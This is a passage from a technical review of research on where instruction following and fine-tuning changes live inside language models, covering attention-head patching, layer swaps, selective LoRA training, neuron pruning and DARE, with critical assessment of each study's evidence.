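First, they average each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. Call this average $\bar a_h$. Next, they shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Japan might go with Santiago. The shuffled prompt $\tilde x$ looks the same but no longer demonstrates the task, and the model usually gets Egypt wrong. Then they set one head's output to its average from the good prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

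$$\mathrm{CIE}(h) = p(y \mid \tilde x,\; a_h := \bar a_h) - p(y \mid \tilde x)$$

This is the head's causal indirect effect. They average it over prompts and tasks, pick the heads with the highest values (the set $\mathcal A$), and add up those heads' average outputs for the task:

$$v = \sum_{h \in \mathcal A} \bar a_h$$

The sum $v$ is the function vector. If it represents "name the capital", adding it to the hidden state of a prompt that contains only "Egypt:" should make the model answer "Cairo", and it often does.

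*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that effective function vectors tend to come only from certain tokens, such as the colon before the answer. In its experiments, function vectors also failed to induce tasks in Gemma 3 models without examples.

### Heads for instructions and heads for examples

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extended the method to instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They used 50 simple tasks, such as giving an antonym, translating a word into Spanish or picking the first of three words. They had Llama 3.1 405B write candidate instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best with each model they tested.

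Instructions have no answers to shuffle, so the experiment used three other kinds of uninformative prompt: random tokens, snippets of Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. Each prompt was roughly as long and as probable as the original instruction. The top heads were similar for all three kinds, although instructions for other tasks gave somewhat different results from the other two.

Adding the resulting instruction vectors to questions given without instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gets about 85% with the actual instructions. The vectors from about 20 heads therefore recover much of an instruction's effect but not all of it.

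The top heads identified using instructions mostly differ from those identified using examples. The two top-20 lists share 7 heads in each Llama 3.2 3B model (base and instruct) and 4 in each Llama 3.1 8B model. This is still far more overlap than expected by chance. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average.

In base models, the heads that appear only in the instruction list are on average several layers deeper than the example heads. After post-training, the two groups are at almost the same depth. The paper suggests that post-training sets up another way to infer the task from an instruction, without changing the example heads.

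The evidence that the example heads don't change is indirect. The base and tuned models have equal *numbers* of shared heads, and in those heads the outputs for instructions and for examples are no more alike after post-training than before. The measured effects are less stable. These are the average rises in the probability of the right answer from patching one of the top 20 heads, in percentage points:

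| Model | Example heads, with examples | Instruction heads, with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 2.56 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.67 |

The effect of the instruction heads roughly doubles after post-training in both the 3B and 8B models. The effect of the example heads nearly doubles in the 3B model but hardly changes in the 8B one. So post-training may well strengthen example heads in some models, even if it leaves them in the same places.

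The table also shows that patching a top instruction head raises the probability of the right answer by less than one percentage point, even in the tuned models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that models infer tasks from instructions more diffusely than from examples, where a few heads have much larger effects. Post-training doesn't consistently narrow the difference. The ratio between the two columns falls from 4.8 to 2.2 in the Llama 8B models, but in OLMo 2 7B it rises from 2.1 in the base model to 2.7 in the final one.

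The researchers also mixed the two methods, for example by taking heads from the instruction list but their average outputs from prompts with examples. Every mixture did worse than a vector whose heads and outputs came from the same method. Instruction heads with outputs from example prompts mostly did better than the reverse, which suggests that the instruction heads also play a minor part in learning from examples. As a control, the researchers built vectors from the lowest-scoring heads and from heads unrelated to either list. These vectors left accuracy at or below the baseline, so adding just any head outputs doesn't produce the result.

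Adding both an instruction vector and an example vector worked better than adding either alone in most cases. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a larger change to the activations rather than from extra information.

The most informative test for locating the change inserts a tuned model's instruction vectors into its base model. In three base models, this brought accuracy close to what the vectors achieve in the tuned model. The later layers of these base models can apparently already use the vectors, which suggests that tuning mainly improved how the earlier layers produce them. But the transfer had little effect or a slightly negative one in the Llama 3.2 models, so this isn't a general rule.

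The OLMo 2 checkpoints also show that only part of the change comes from instruction tuning. The vectors work better after supervised fine-tuning and better still after DPO, but the final reinforcement-learning stage adds little.

The tasks are very simple, which is a serious weakness. The base OLMo 2 7B gets 82.4% with the five best instructions per task, and the final version gets 83.6%. The gain is larger in Llama 3.1 8B, from 76.7% to 85.1%, but even there the base model follows most of these instructions. So the tests can detect a change in which heads are involved, but they hardly cover the abilities that instruction tuning adds, such as writing a full reply to an open-ended request. The paper recommends tests on longer and more natural tasks.

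They also suggest, but haven't tested, that instruction heads might respond strongly to words that convey instructions. This would fit the rise in instruction-verb pairs that Wu and colleagues found in early heads.

Sun and colleagues, who copied tuned weights rather than activations into a base model, also think that the heads do not act alone. They suggest that neurons in shallow layers probably produce the signal that an instruction is present. Heads in the middle layers collect this signal and pass it on, and later components turn it into a response. If that is right, a head can move up the ranking because tuning changed the neurons that feed it.

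### Backup heads and heads that work in pairs

Ranking heads one at a time can give a score of zero to two heads that matter as a pair. If each head carries enough information to produce the answer, removing either one changes nothing because the other is enough. Copying a single head into an uninformative run also changes nothing if the answer requires both.

In larger models, other heads can compensate for much of the effect of disabling a few. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) disabled the five heads in each model that were best at continuing repeated sequences. The effect was only 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large, which the paper treats as extreme cases of compensation. Function vectors avoid this problem because they come from adding a head's output rather than removing it, but they can still miss heads that work only in combination with others.

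In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues at the UKP Lab in Darmstadt found signs of such partnerships between layers rather than heads. In their patching experiments, they gave OLMo 2 models an instruction such as "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color." followed by an animal. They saved the hidden states of the instruction's last token, usually the full stop. Then they replaced the instruction with a filler token and copied the saved states into it at one or two layers.

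The score was the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which was 1 if that answer was the model's most probable token, 1/2 if it was the second most probable, and so on. Some pairs of layers improved the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. When the question was whether an animal can fly, layers 3 and 7 together improved the 1B model's score much more than either did alone, as did layers 3 and 4.

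Part of this could come from using reciprocal rank as the score. If the answer starts at rank 100 and each of two patches divides its rank by ten, either patch alone raises the reciprocal rank by 0.09 (from 0.01 to 0.1), but both together raise it by 0.99 (from 0.01 to 1). The paper reports the same pattern for the answer's raw score before softmax, which doesn't have this problem. But its significance test used the ten pairs with the largest combined effect for each task, which favours pairs whose combination did unusually well.

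The finding that the model has summarised the instruction by the full stop, before it sees the animal, is easier to accept. Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced attention from the full stop in 1B models. For three of the four instructions they compared, the models used nearly the same heads in layers 0 to 3 and different heads in later layers. The fourth instruction had two sentences, and the early heads matched those for the other instructions at the end of the first sentence. They conclude that the early layers summarise any instruction in much the same way, and that the summary then determines which later heads the model uses.

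They compared base and tuned models and concluded that both can build the same summaries, but that a summary can select the later processing only after tuning. The first claim is consistent with the finding that base models can use instruction vectors. The second is less certain, because the comparison of heads they describe in most detail is between tasks rather than between training stages. They also assume that the OLMo 2 DPO model skipped supervised fine-tuning, although it went through that stage before DPO.

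Which heads count as instruction heads also depends on the definition. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* compared its lexical task heads with the top 20 function-vector heads and found little overlap, although both kinds of head represent the task.

A small coding error can change which heads appear important. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows that setting a slice of the attention layer's output to zero, a natural way to try to switch off a head, does not work because the output matrix has already mixed the heads together. On a copying task, none of the five heads this method ranked highest were in the top five from a correct version. With the correct method, the ranking was stable on new data and the top heads clearly mattered more than random ones, so the problem lies in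 the implementation rather than in the idea of removing heads.

### How fine-tuning spreads influence across heads

Patching every head is slow, so some researchers estimate influence from gradients instead. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*, multiply a head's attention weights $\Gamma$ by how strongly the loss $L$ responds to them, and average over $N$ examples:

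$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \Gamma^{\top} \frac{\partial L(x_i)}{\partial \Gamma}$$

They computed this before and after fine-tuning on seven datasets covering mathematics, programming and everyday reasoning. They summarised how unequal the heads' influence is with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if all heads have the same influence and close to 1 if a single head has nearly all of it.

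| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.42 | 0.38 |

In all three models, tuning spread influence more evenly across the attention heads, although a few still had far more than the rest. A general drop in gradients as the model improves can't explain the more even spread, because the Gini coefficient doesn't change when all the values shrink by the same factor. The patterns for different tasks also became less alike after tuning. Zhao, Du and colleagues therefore describe fine-tuning as strengthening the heads relevant to each task.

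They also argue that the change for a complex task is a combination of the changes for simpler ones. For mathematics problems that the model must solve by writing code, a weighted sum of the changes from a mathematics dataset and a programming dataset fits with an $R^2$ of 0.97. This pair fit better than the others they tried, which is some evidence that the pattern reflects the skills involved. The high $R^2$ alone is weaker evidence, because even unrelated datasets would fit fairly well if fine-tuning on anything raises the influence of many of the same heads.

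The heads' influence changed fastest in the first steps of training. The paper infers that changing a few parameters can reshape the pattern, but the experiments used full fine-tuning, where every weight can change from the first step. The experiments show that a little training is enough to reshape the pattern, but they don't show that changing only a few weights would be.

None of this involves an intervention, and the authors acknowledge that they did not examine how the influence of individual heads affects performance. The Gini coefficient also does not measure depth, so it would stay the same if tuning moved influence from layer 2 to layer 20. Tuning only selected heads would test more directly whether the task depends on them.

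## Swapping layers and training only some of them

To find out which layers matter, researchers can move tuned layers into a base model, or freeze most of the base model and train the rest. They sometimes use both experiments to support the same claim, but only moving tuned layers examines the change ordinary tuning made.

### Moving a change and training a new one

Let $\theta$ be the base weights, $\Delta$ the change that ordinary tuning makes to them, and $\Delta_S$ the part of that change in a chosen group of layers $S$.

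| Experiment | Resulting weights | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Insert tuned layers into the base model | $\theta + \Delta_S$ | Is this part of the change enough? |
| Restore base layers in the tuned model | $\theta + \Delta - \Delta_S$ | Does the behaviour need this part? |
| Freeze the other layers and train $S$ | $\theta + \Delta'_S$ | Would *some* change to these layers be enough? |

In the last row, $\Delta'_S$ comes from a new training run, and nothing forces it to resemble $\Delta_S$.

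A layer that contributes little in ordinary tuning can still produce the whole behavior when it is the only layer trained. Suppose a model replies to a request once a certain score reaches 0.5, and the base model's score is 0. Ordinary tuning raises the score by 0.9 through layer 3 and by 0.1 through layer 8. Inserting the tuned layer 3 makes the base model reply, while inserting the tuned layer 8 doesn't, so the swaps correctly show that most of the change came from layer 3. But if you train the base model with everything except layer 8 frozen, the loss stays high until the score rises, so training keeps changing layer 8 until that layer alone raises the score enough for the model to reply.

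Selective training therefore shows which layers *can* produce a behaviour, which is useful when there is too little memory to train the whole model. If the chosen layers fail to produce the behaviour, the result is also hard to interpret, because they may only have needed more steps or a higher learning rate.

Swaps can be misleading when layers work in pairs or back each other up, as attention heads can. Inserting one tuned layer into the base model does nothing if the behaviour needs changes in two layers, and restoring one base layer in the tuned model does nothing if either change is enough. Swapping in both directions distinguishes these cases. But any swap joins layers that never trained together, so a small drop in performance may come from the mismatch.

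### Where base and tuned OLMo 2 models differ

Zhao and colleagues tried both swapping layers and training only some of them in their study of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which covers OLMo 2 from 1 to 32 billion parameters and Mistral 7B. They began by comparing the hidden states of the released base and SFT checkpoints. In the 32B model, the similarity between them, measured by CKA, stays above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then falls to about 0.94 in the last layer, which is still high.

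The distance between the two models' average hidden states grows more sharply, from under 1 in most layers to over 12 at the end. This distance isn't scaled by the length of the vectors, and the hidden states also get much larger in the last fifth of the layers, in both base and tuned models. Several other measures, such as how many directions the hidden states use, follow almost the same curve in both. Much of what makes the late layers distinctive was therefore present before tuning.

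Zhao and colleagues also tried to predict the next token directly from each layer's hidden state. In the 32B model, accuracy stays below 5% for the first 50 layers, then climbs above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, before falling to 52% in the last layer. They link this rise to the emergence of task adaptation. But a hidden state can contain the answer long before the next token can be predicted directly from it, so low accuracy at layer 40 doesn't show that the adaptation is missing there.

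The J-shaped curve of weight changes in the attention matrices comes from Zhao and colleagues' own fine-tuning of the models on a downstream dataset, so it doesn't show how far the weights moved between the released checkpoints. In the 13B model, weight change and cosine similarity have a correlation of −0.79 across layers, but any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other.

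### Swaps that move a score by 0.003

Zhao and colleagues then swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT models. In the 13B model with the base output head, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, and replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002. Replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003, or three more correct answers per 1,000 questions.

They acknowledge that these effects are small but point out that the pattern recurs across datasets and models. They suggest that the late layers depend more closely on neighbouring layers, while the middle layers store what the model learns in fine-tuning. The recurrence is some evidence for the pattern, but the differences are too small to support such a specific explanation.

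MMLU is also a poor choice for locating instruction following. It mostly tests knowledge that the base model already has, so even replacing every layer might not change the score much. The swaps would be far more informative if they were scored on something the two models clearly differ on, such as how often they answer a request instead of continuing it.

### Training one segment at a time

For the selective-training test, Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five equal segments and added LoRA adapters to some of them, keeping the total number of trainable parameters roughly constant. These are the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

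| Model | LoRA on all layers | Best choice of segments | Relative depth of those segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 37.5% | 0.2–0.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27% | 30% | 0.2–0.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 29% | 32% | 0.2–0.6 |

Segments at either end of the model did worse. Training only the first fifth of the layers gave 22% in the 13B model and 25% in the 32B model. Training only the last fifth in the 1B model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all layers.

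The paper calls the best segment of the 7B model "upper-middle", but in its own notation this is the second fifth from the input, a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4. Harada and colleagues found the strongest correlation between weight change and improvement higher up, at a relative depth of 0.6.

The gain in the 7B model is too large to be sampling noise, but the other two gains are less certain. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the difference between two accuracies near 30% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The table also shows the best of several settings, and choosing the best after seeing the scores tends to exaggerate the gain.

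If the total number of trainable parameters is held constant, an adapter confined to one fifth of the layers can have about five times the rank in each layer, so comparing it with all-layer LoRA changes both the location and the rank. Comparing a middle segment with an end segment that has the same number of layers keeps the rank the same.

It is also odd that the 32B model barely beats the 7B model with LoRA on all layers, and that its best score is lower than the 7B model's. A model more than four times the size should be much better at grade-school mathematics. Something, perhaps short training or the expected answer format, may be holding the scores down, and the best layers to train could be different without it.

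Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on the 13B model with ten segments and ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic statements. Accuracy rises from 45.0% for the first segment to 47.7% for the fifth, then falls to 45.0% for the seventh, 42.2% for the eighth and 38.2% for the last. Zhao and colleagues describe relative depths of 0.2 to 0.8 as a broad plateau, but in these results it seems to end at about 0.6. If the task is the usual yes-or-no judgement of toxicity, guessing would score about 50%, so even with the best segment the model may not have learned the task.

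The paper also argues that training the middle layers avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys earlier abilities. Its evidence is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. On text from IFEval, the 13B base model has a perplexity of 14.53. This rises to 14.54 after training the middle layers, 14.61 after training the first fifth of the layers, 14.65 after training the last fifth, and 14.70 after training all layers, so the largest increase is about 1%. A perplexity close to the base model's could mean that the model kept its knowledge, or just that training changed it less. The middle layers in this test are at depths of 0.4 to 0.8, which doesn't match any of the best settings for GSM8K.

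None of these training tests measures how well the models follow instructions, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that effective alignment is located in particular layers. The results do show that the hidden states of the base and SFT models diverge most near the output and that, at least in the 7B model, LoRA in the lower-middle layers worked better for grade-school mathematics than LoRA spread across all layers. The swap results are too weak to show that ordinary tuning places instruction following in the middle layers, and none of the results show that the top layers overwrite older knowledge.

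### When the first layer is enough

A second study gives some support for training the middle layers. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) applied rank-1 LoRA to 16 of the 48 layers of a 14B Qwen2.5 model at a time, comparing layers 5–20, 17–32 and 25–40. Layers 17–32 gave the best balance between safety and reasoning, matching all-layer training on two reasoning benchmarks and scoring slightly lower on two coding benchmarks. However, the goal was to add safe behaviour without losing reasoning ability, and the best layers for that may not be the best for teaching a model to answer requests.

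Results from preference tuning look quite different. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) trained only the bottom or top layers of two Llama models and scored them on open-ended requests. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for response length:

| Model and trained layers | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, top layer | 3.5% | 5.85 |
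| Llama 3.2 3B, bottom layer | 9.5% | 6.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top layer | 4.0% | 5.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bottom layer | 14.9% | 7.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top three layers | 4.1% | 6.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bottom three layers | 16.4% | 7.40 |

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. It uses the same learning rate and nearly the same wording, so it probably describes the same experiment rather than a replication.

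The bottom layer has a structural advantage because its output affects every later layer. Training it may work a bit like finding a better prompt, where changing the input makes the rest of the model use abilities it already has. The top layer can only adjust a hidden state that is nearly finished. This would explain the result without assuming that ordinary preference tuning changes the bottom layer most.

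The study didn't train the middle layers alone, so training only those might work even better. It also used one learning rate throughout, which may have suited the bottom layers better than the others. Its results still count against a general rule that the top and bottom layers are bad places to train.

### Restoring old layers after further tuning

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, ran a swap test with a more sensitive score. They fine-tuned five models on each of five datasets, which include general requests, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Then they restored the original weights in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured the loss on test data from the same dataset. A large rise in loss means that the model depends on the changes in those layers.

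The order of importance is similar across datasets, with an average rank correlation between datasets that ranges from 0.61 in Phi-3 Mini to 0.87 in Llama 2 13B Chat. But all five models were already chat or instruct models, so the test only locates changes from further tuning.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the important layers before fine-tuning. For each layer, they computed the average CKA between its hidden states and those of its neighbours in the same model. A low value means the hidden states change quickly at that depth. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the hidden states change most between layers 8 and 14 and very little after layer 15.

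Restoring the old weights does the most damage in the layers where hidden states change fastest. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the rank correlation between CKA and the resulting loss ranges from −0.84 to −0.88 across datasets. These layers overlap with layers 10 to 15, where Zhao, Ziser and Cohen found that multi-task tuning made Llama 2 7B resemble its single-task controls. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods have little in common.

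The prediction fails for the base version of Llama 2 7B, where the correlations range from −0.31 to 0.15, so we can't use it to find where a base model changes when it first learns to follow instructions.

Even in the chat models, the correlations may look stronger than they are. Neighbouring groups share most of their layers, so the 28 groups provide far fewer than 28 independent observations. A layer that transforms its input a lot may also be sensitive to any change in its weights. Adding random changes of the same size to the weights would show how much of the effect comes from this sensitivity.

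Liu and colleagues then trained only the five layers with the lowest CKA in Llama 2 7B Chat. Over the first 50 steps on Dolly, a set of general requests, the test loss was close to that of full training and lower than when they trained the five layers with the highest CKA. This only compares the layers expected to work best with those expected to work worst, which are probably mostly in the upper half, where hidden states hardly change. Five random layers from the lower half might have done just as well as the five with the lowest CKA.

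At layer 12 of the Llama 2 chat model, removing the direction along which hidden states vary most changed stock phrases, such as the opening line, in 62% of responses. The answers kept their meaning in 87% of cases. The same kind of removal at layer 6 or 20 did not change the final answers. This suggests that one direction at a particular depth strongly influences how this chat model presents its answers, though the direction may have existed before tuning.

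### Learning which weight changes to keep

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, combine a kind of swap with selective training. They first tune the model, usually with LoRA, and then give each weight matrix $i$ a dial $\gamma_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_i^{\text{mask}} = \theta_i + \gamma_i \Delta_i$$

The method freezes the weights and trains the dials to keep the loss low while limiting how many matrices keep their changes. Turning a dial to 0 removes that matrix's change, so this is a gradual version of restoring base weights. The paper counts each matrix as a "layer", which gives Llama 2 7B 225 layers.

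They report almost 90% overlap between the important matrices for three instruction datasets, which differ in content and range from 1,000 to 52,000 examples. The overlap is a Jaccard similarity, the number of matrices in both sets divided by the number in either. Because they count the top 75% of matrices as important, two random sets would have a similarity of 0.60. At a similarity of 0.90, two sets of 169 matrices share about 160, compared with about 127 for random sets. The overlap is therefore greater than chance would produce, but by less than "90%" suggests.

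The procedure may also contribute to the agreement. When Shi and colleagues changed only the starting values of the dials, the similarity between the selected sets was 0.78 to 0.88, so this altered the selection at least as much as switching datasets did. The similarity between the sets selected for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B was 0.66 to 0.75, not far above chance.

Next they trained Llama 2 7B with the least important quarter or so of the matrices frozen, and compared this with freezing the same number at random, at the start of the stack or at the end. GPT-4o scored the responses to two sets of open-ended prompts:

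| Frozen matrices | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 3.98 |
| Least important | 5.90 | 4.15 |
| Random, first draw | 5.72 | 3.96 |
| Random, second draw | 5.62 | 3.89 |
| First in the stack | 5.58 | 3.71 |
| Last in the stack | 5.65 | 3.99 |

Freezing the selected matrices works best, and the advantage is probably real, though small. In 12 further comparisons across three models, two datasets, and both LoRA and full tuning, freezing the matrices chosen by this method raised the MT-Bench score every time, by 0.10 to 0.27. Freezing random matrices also does almost no harm, and most of the benefit of tuning remains whichever quarter of the matrices is frozen. Freezing the first layers does the most harm on MT-Bench, while freezing the last layers does none. This pattern fits the preference-tuning results better than it fits the idea that the first layers don't matter.

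Shi and colleagues also trained only the top 30% of matrices in Mistral 7B. This scored 4.75 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.68 for LoRA on everything and 4.39 for training the top 10%. They didn't include random sets in this comparison, but another of their experiments is a rough substitute. When they chose Mistral's 30% using the ranking from Llama 2 7B, the score was 4.60, only 0.15 points lower than with Mistral's own ranking, so other choices may well have worked too.

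LISA, a training method from 2024, also shows that training needn't favour particular layers. According to *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), it freezes most layers at random during training and can match or beat full fine-tuning on the same memory budget. LISA keeps drawing new random layers, so most layers get some training eventually, and its results don't show that a fixed random set would be enough.

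### Choosing attention heads

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) include random heads as a control in *LoFiT*, a method that leaves all the pretrained weights unchanged. It first multiplies the output $z$ of every attention head by trainable factors, $z \leftarrow (1 + A) \odot z$, with a penalty that keeps most factors small. It then selects the heads with the largest factors, discards the factors, and trains one vector $v$ for each selected head, which it adds to the head's output, $z \leftarrow z + v$.

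The team selected about 3% of the heads in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, which means 32 heads in Llama 2 7B. They tested them on TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong), MQuAKE (reasoning from made-up facts) and CLUTRR (working out family relationships). Average accuracy across models and tasks was:

| Where the added vectors go | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (untuned model) | 38.5% |
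| Heads in one selected layer | 67.2% |
| Random heads | 69.4% |
| Heads selected by LoFiT | 73.4% |

Random heads provide almost nine tenths of the improvement. Selecting heads helps most on TruthfulQA, where it raises Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 46.6% to 58.1%. Random heads slightly beat the selected ones on CLUTRR in Llama 2 13B. Concentrating the vectors in one layer does worse on average than scattering them at random.

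LoFiT selects different heads for different tasks, often at different depths. In Llama 2 13B, using the heads chosen for MQuAKE gives 49.0% on TruthfulQA, worse than the 54.3% from random heads. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found similar rankings across instruction datasets, but those datasets are all for general assistance, and selections of 75% of the matrices can differ much less than selections of 3% of the heads. LoFiT's tasks also test truthfulness and reasoning, so its selections don't show which heads matter for instruction following.

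*ALPS* (2025) likewise ranks heads before tuning, then trains only about 10% of the attention parameters. FocalLoRA, which Shi, Wan and colleagues present in *Don’t Forget the Enjoin* (2025), trains far fewer parameters and deals more directly with instruction following. It trains a model to obey the system instruction, which the developer places at the top of a conversation, when a user asks for something incompatible, such as answers in English when the system instruction requires French.

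FocalLoRA identifies the heads whose attention changes most when two instructions conflict. It then trains only the query and key weights of those heads, using an extra loss term that rewards attention to the system instruction. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it trains about 1.5 million of them (0.0188%), and the reported gain in compliance with system instructions is 35.52%.

The large gain from so few parameters shows that a small change to attention can alter which instruction a model follows. It doesn't show that these heads are special. LoFiT's results are a good reason to compare them with random heads trained using the same loss. The code for FocalLoRA includes an example that uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model that already follows instructions. The training also specifies where the chosen heads should attend. FocalLoRA adds a new change on top of whatever ordinary instruction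 tuning did to those heads.

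## Pruning and neuron studies of instruction following

In pruning, a researcher switches off some weights or neurons in a trained model and checks which abilities get worse, whereas training selected layers adds a new change to the model.

### What a removal test has to rule out

Suppose you switch off 300 neurons that you think handle instructions, and the model gets much worse at obeying requests. Switching off any 300 neurons might have done the same, or these 300 might be neurons that the model needs for everything. Random sets of the same size test the first possibility, and an unrelated ability tests the second. With made-up numbers, a convincing result would look like this:

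| Neurons switched off | Requests obeyed | Factual questions right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% |
| 300 suspected neurons | 40% | 59% |
| 300 random neurons | 79% | 60% |

Random controls can overturn a conclusion about what particular hidden units do. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), switching off hidden units that seemed to handle grammar lowered accuracy on a grammar test, but switching off random ones lowered it by almost the same amount.

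*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) shows why studies should also test an unrelated ability. It describes a few "keystone neurons" whose removal makes an instruct model fail at everything. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming drops to zero only when nearly 10% of all neurons are removed at random. Removing the keystone neurons therefore does far more damage than removing the same number at random, and a researcher who tested only instruction following could mistake them for instruction neurons.

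*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contribute most to language tasks. Accuracy falls by 19.6 percentage points on those tasks and by 0.4 points in other domains.

Researchers can switch off a neuron by setting it to zero, to its average value, or to its value on a contrasting input. The neuron may rarely be zero in normal use, so setting it to zero may make the rest of the model fail simply because it receives an unusual input. The pattern in the Qwen model holds for all three methods.

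### Neurons that fire often on instructions

In *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to instructions, before and after tuning. They collected 200 instructions in each of six categories: classification, code, general questions, text generation, mathematics and summarisation. People wrote half of the instructions in each category, and an AI model generated the other half.

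For each instruction, they calculated how often every feed-forward neuron had an activation above zero:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[a_{i,t} > 0\right]$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is neuron $i$'s activation at token $t$, the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The neurons in the top percentile of $p_i$ are "instruction-specific" for that instruction.

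Taking a top percentile makes the set small by definition. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, so the top 1% would contain about 3,500 neurons for any text. The rule also treats an activation of 0.001 the same as one of 5, and it doesn't compare instructions with ordinary text, so a neuron that fires on nearly every English word would count as specific to every instruction.

Zhang and colleagues then measured the overlap between these sets using Jaccard similarity. Two instructions from the same category generally share more neurons than two from different categories, most clearly for classification, summarisation, code and mathematics. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons respond to the core of an instruction and are little affected by its wording.

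But their comparison doesn't separate the two. Requests for code share words like "list" and "function", and mathematics problems share numbers. Classification and summarisation overlap a lot, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to shared skills, but the human-written instructions for both come from the FLAN collection and may share its stock phrasing. Comparing "Summarise this review" with "Classify this review", each followed by the same review, would be a better test.

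They repeated the measurement on LLaMA-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5-MoE, each in a base and a tuned version. Qwen1.5-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 60 smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of a single one, and a router picks four of them for each token.

In the LLaMA and Mistral models, the selected neurons are common in the early layers, scarce in the middle and common again near the output. This distribution hardly changes with tuning, but the individual neurons do:

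| Model | Jaccard similarity before and after tuning, across the six categories |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.56–0.62 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.51–0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38–0.43 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.44–0.59 |

If the two sets are the same size, a similarity of 0.6 means they share 75% of their neurons, and 0.4 means 57%. Two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would have a similarity of about 0.005. So most of the neurons that fire most often on an instruction in the tuned model already did so in the base model. The router in Qwen1.5-MoE changes even less. For a given instruction, the rates at which it selects each expert before and after tuning have a correlation of 0.91–0.94.

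Zhang and colleagues also report that tuning increases the number of instruction-specific neurons, mainly in the early and late layers. This is odd because selecting neurons by a fixed percentile fixes how many are selected, apart from ties. If the early and late layers gain instruction-specific neurons, the middle layers should lose about as many.

The abstract claims that these neurons have a critical role in carrying out instructions, but Zhang and colleagues don't test this because they never switch the neurons off. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) does remove neurons, chosen by their average activation. Zeroing the most active 1% cut performance on medical tasks by 20%, and zeroing the most active 5% cut it by 62.6%. The only other condition removed all neurons. Without randomly chosen sets for comparison, the most active neurons may matter for every task.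 Tuned models also suffered less than their base models from losing the top 1%, so a difference in damage between the two can reflect how robust each model is, and not only what the removed neurons do.

### Why a random tenth of the change is enough

Removing a neuron from a tuned model removes both what tuning changed and what the neuron already did in the base model. Pruning only the change restores the base weights, so a weight that tuning moved from 0.0200 to 0.0202 goes back to 0.0200 rather than to zero.

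Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that they could undo most of the change if they scaled up the rest. Their method, DARE (short for "drop and rescale"), drops each weight's change $\delta_j$ with probability $p$ and divides the surviving ones by $1-p$:

$$\hat\delta_j = \frac{m_j}{1-p}\,\delta_j, \qquad m_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } 1-p\\ 0 & \text{with probability } p\end{cases}$$

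On average, $\hat\delta_j$ equals $(1-p)\,\delta_j/(1-p) = \delta_j$, so the expected output of a matrix stays the same. With $p = 0.9$, a tenth of the changes remain, each multiplied by 10.

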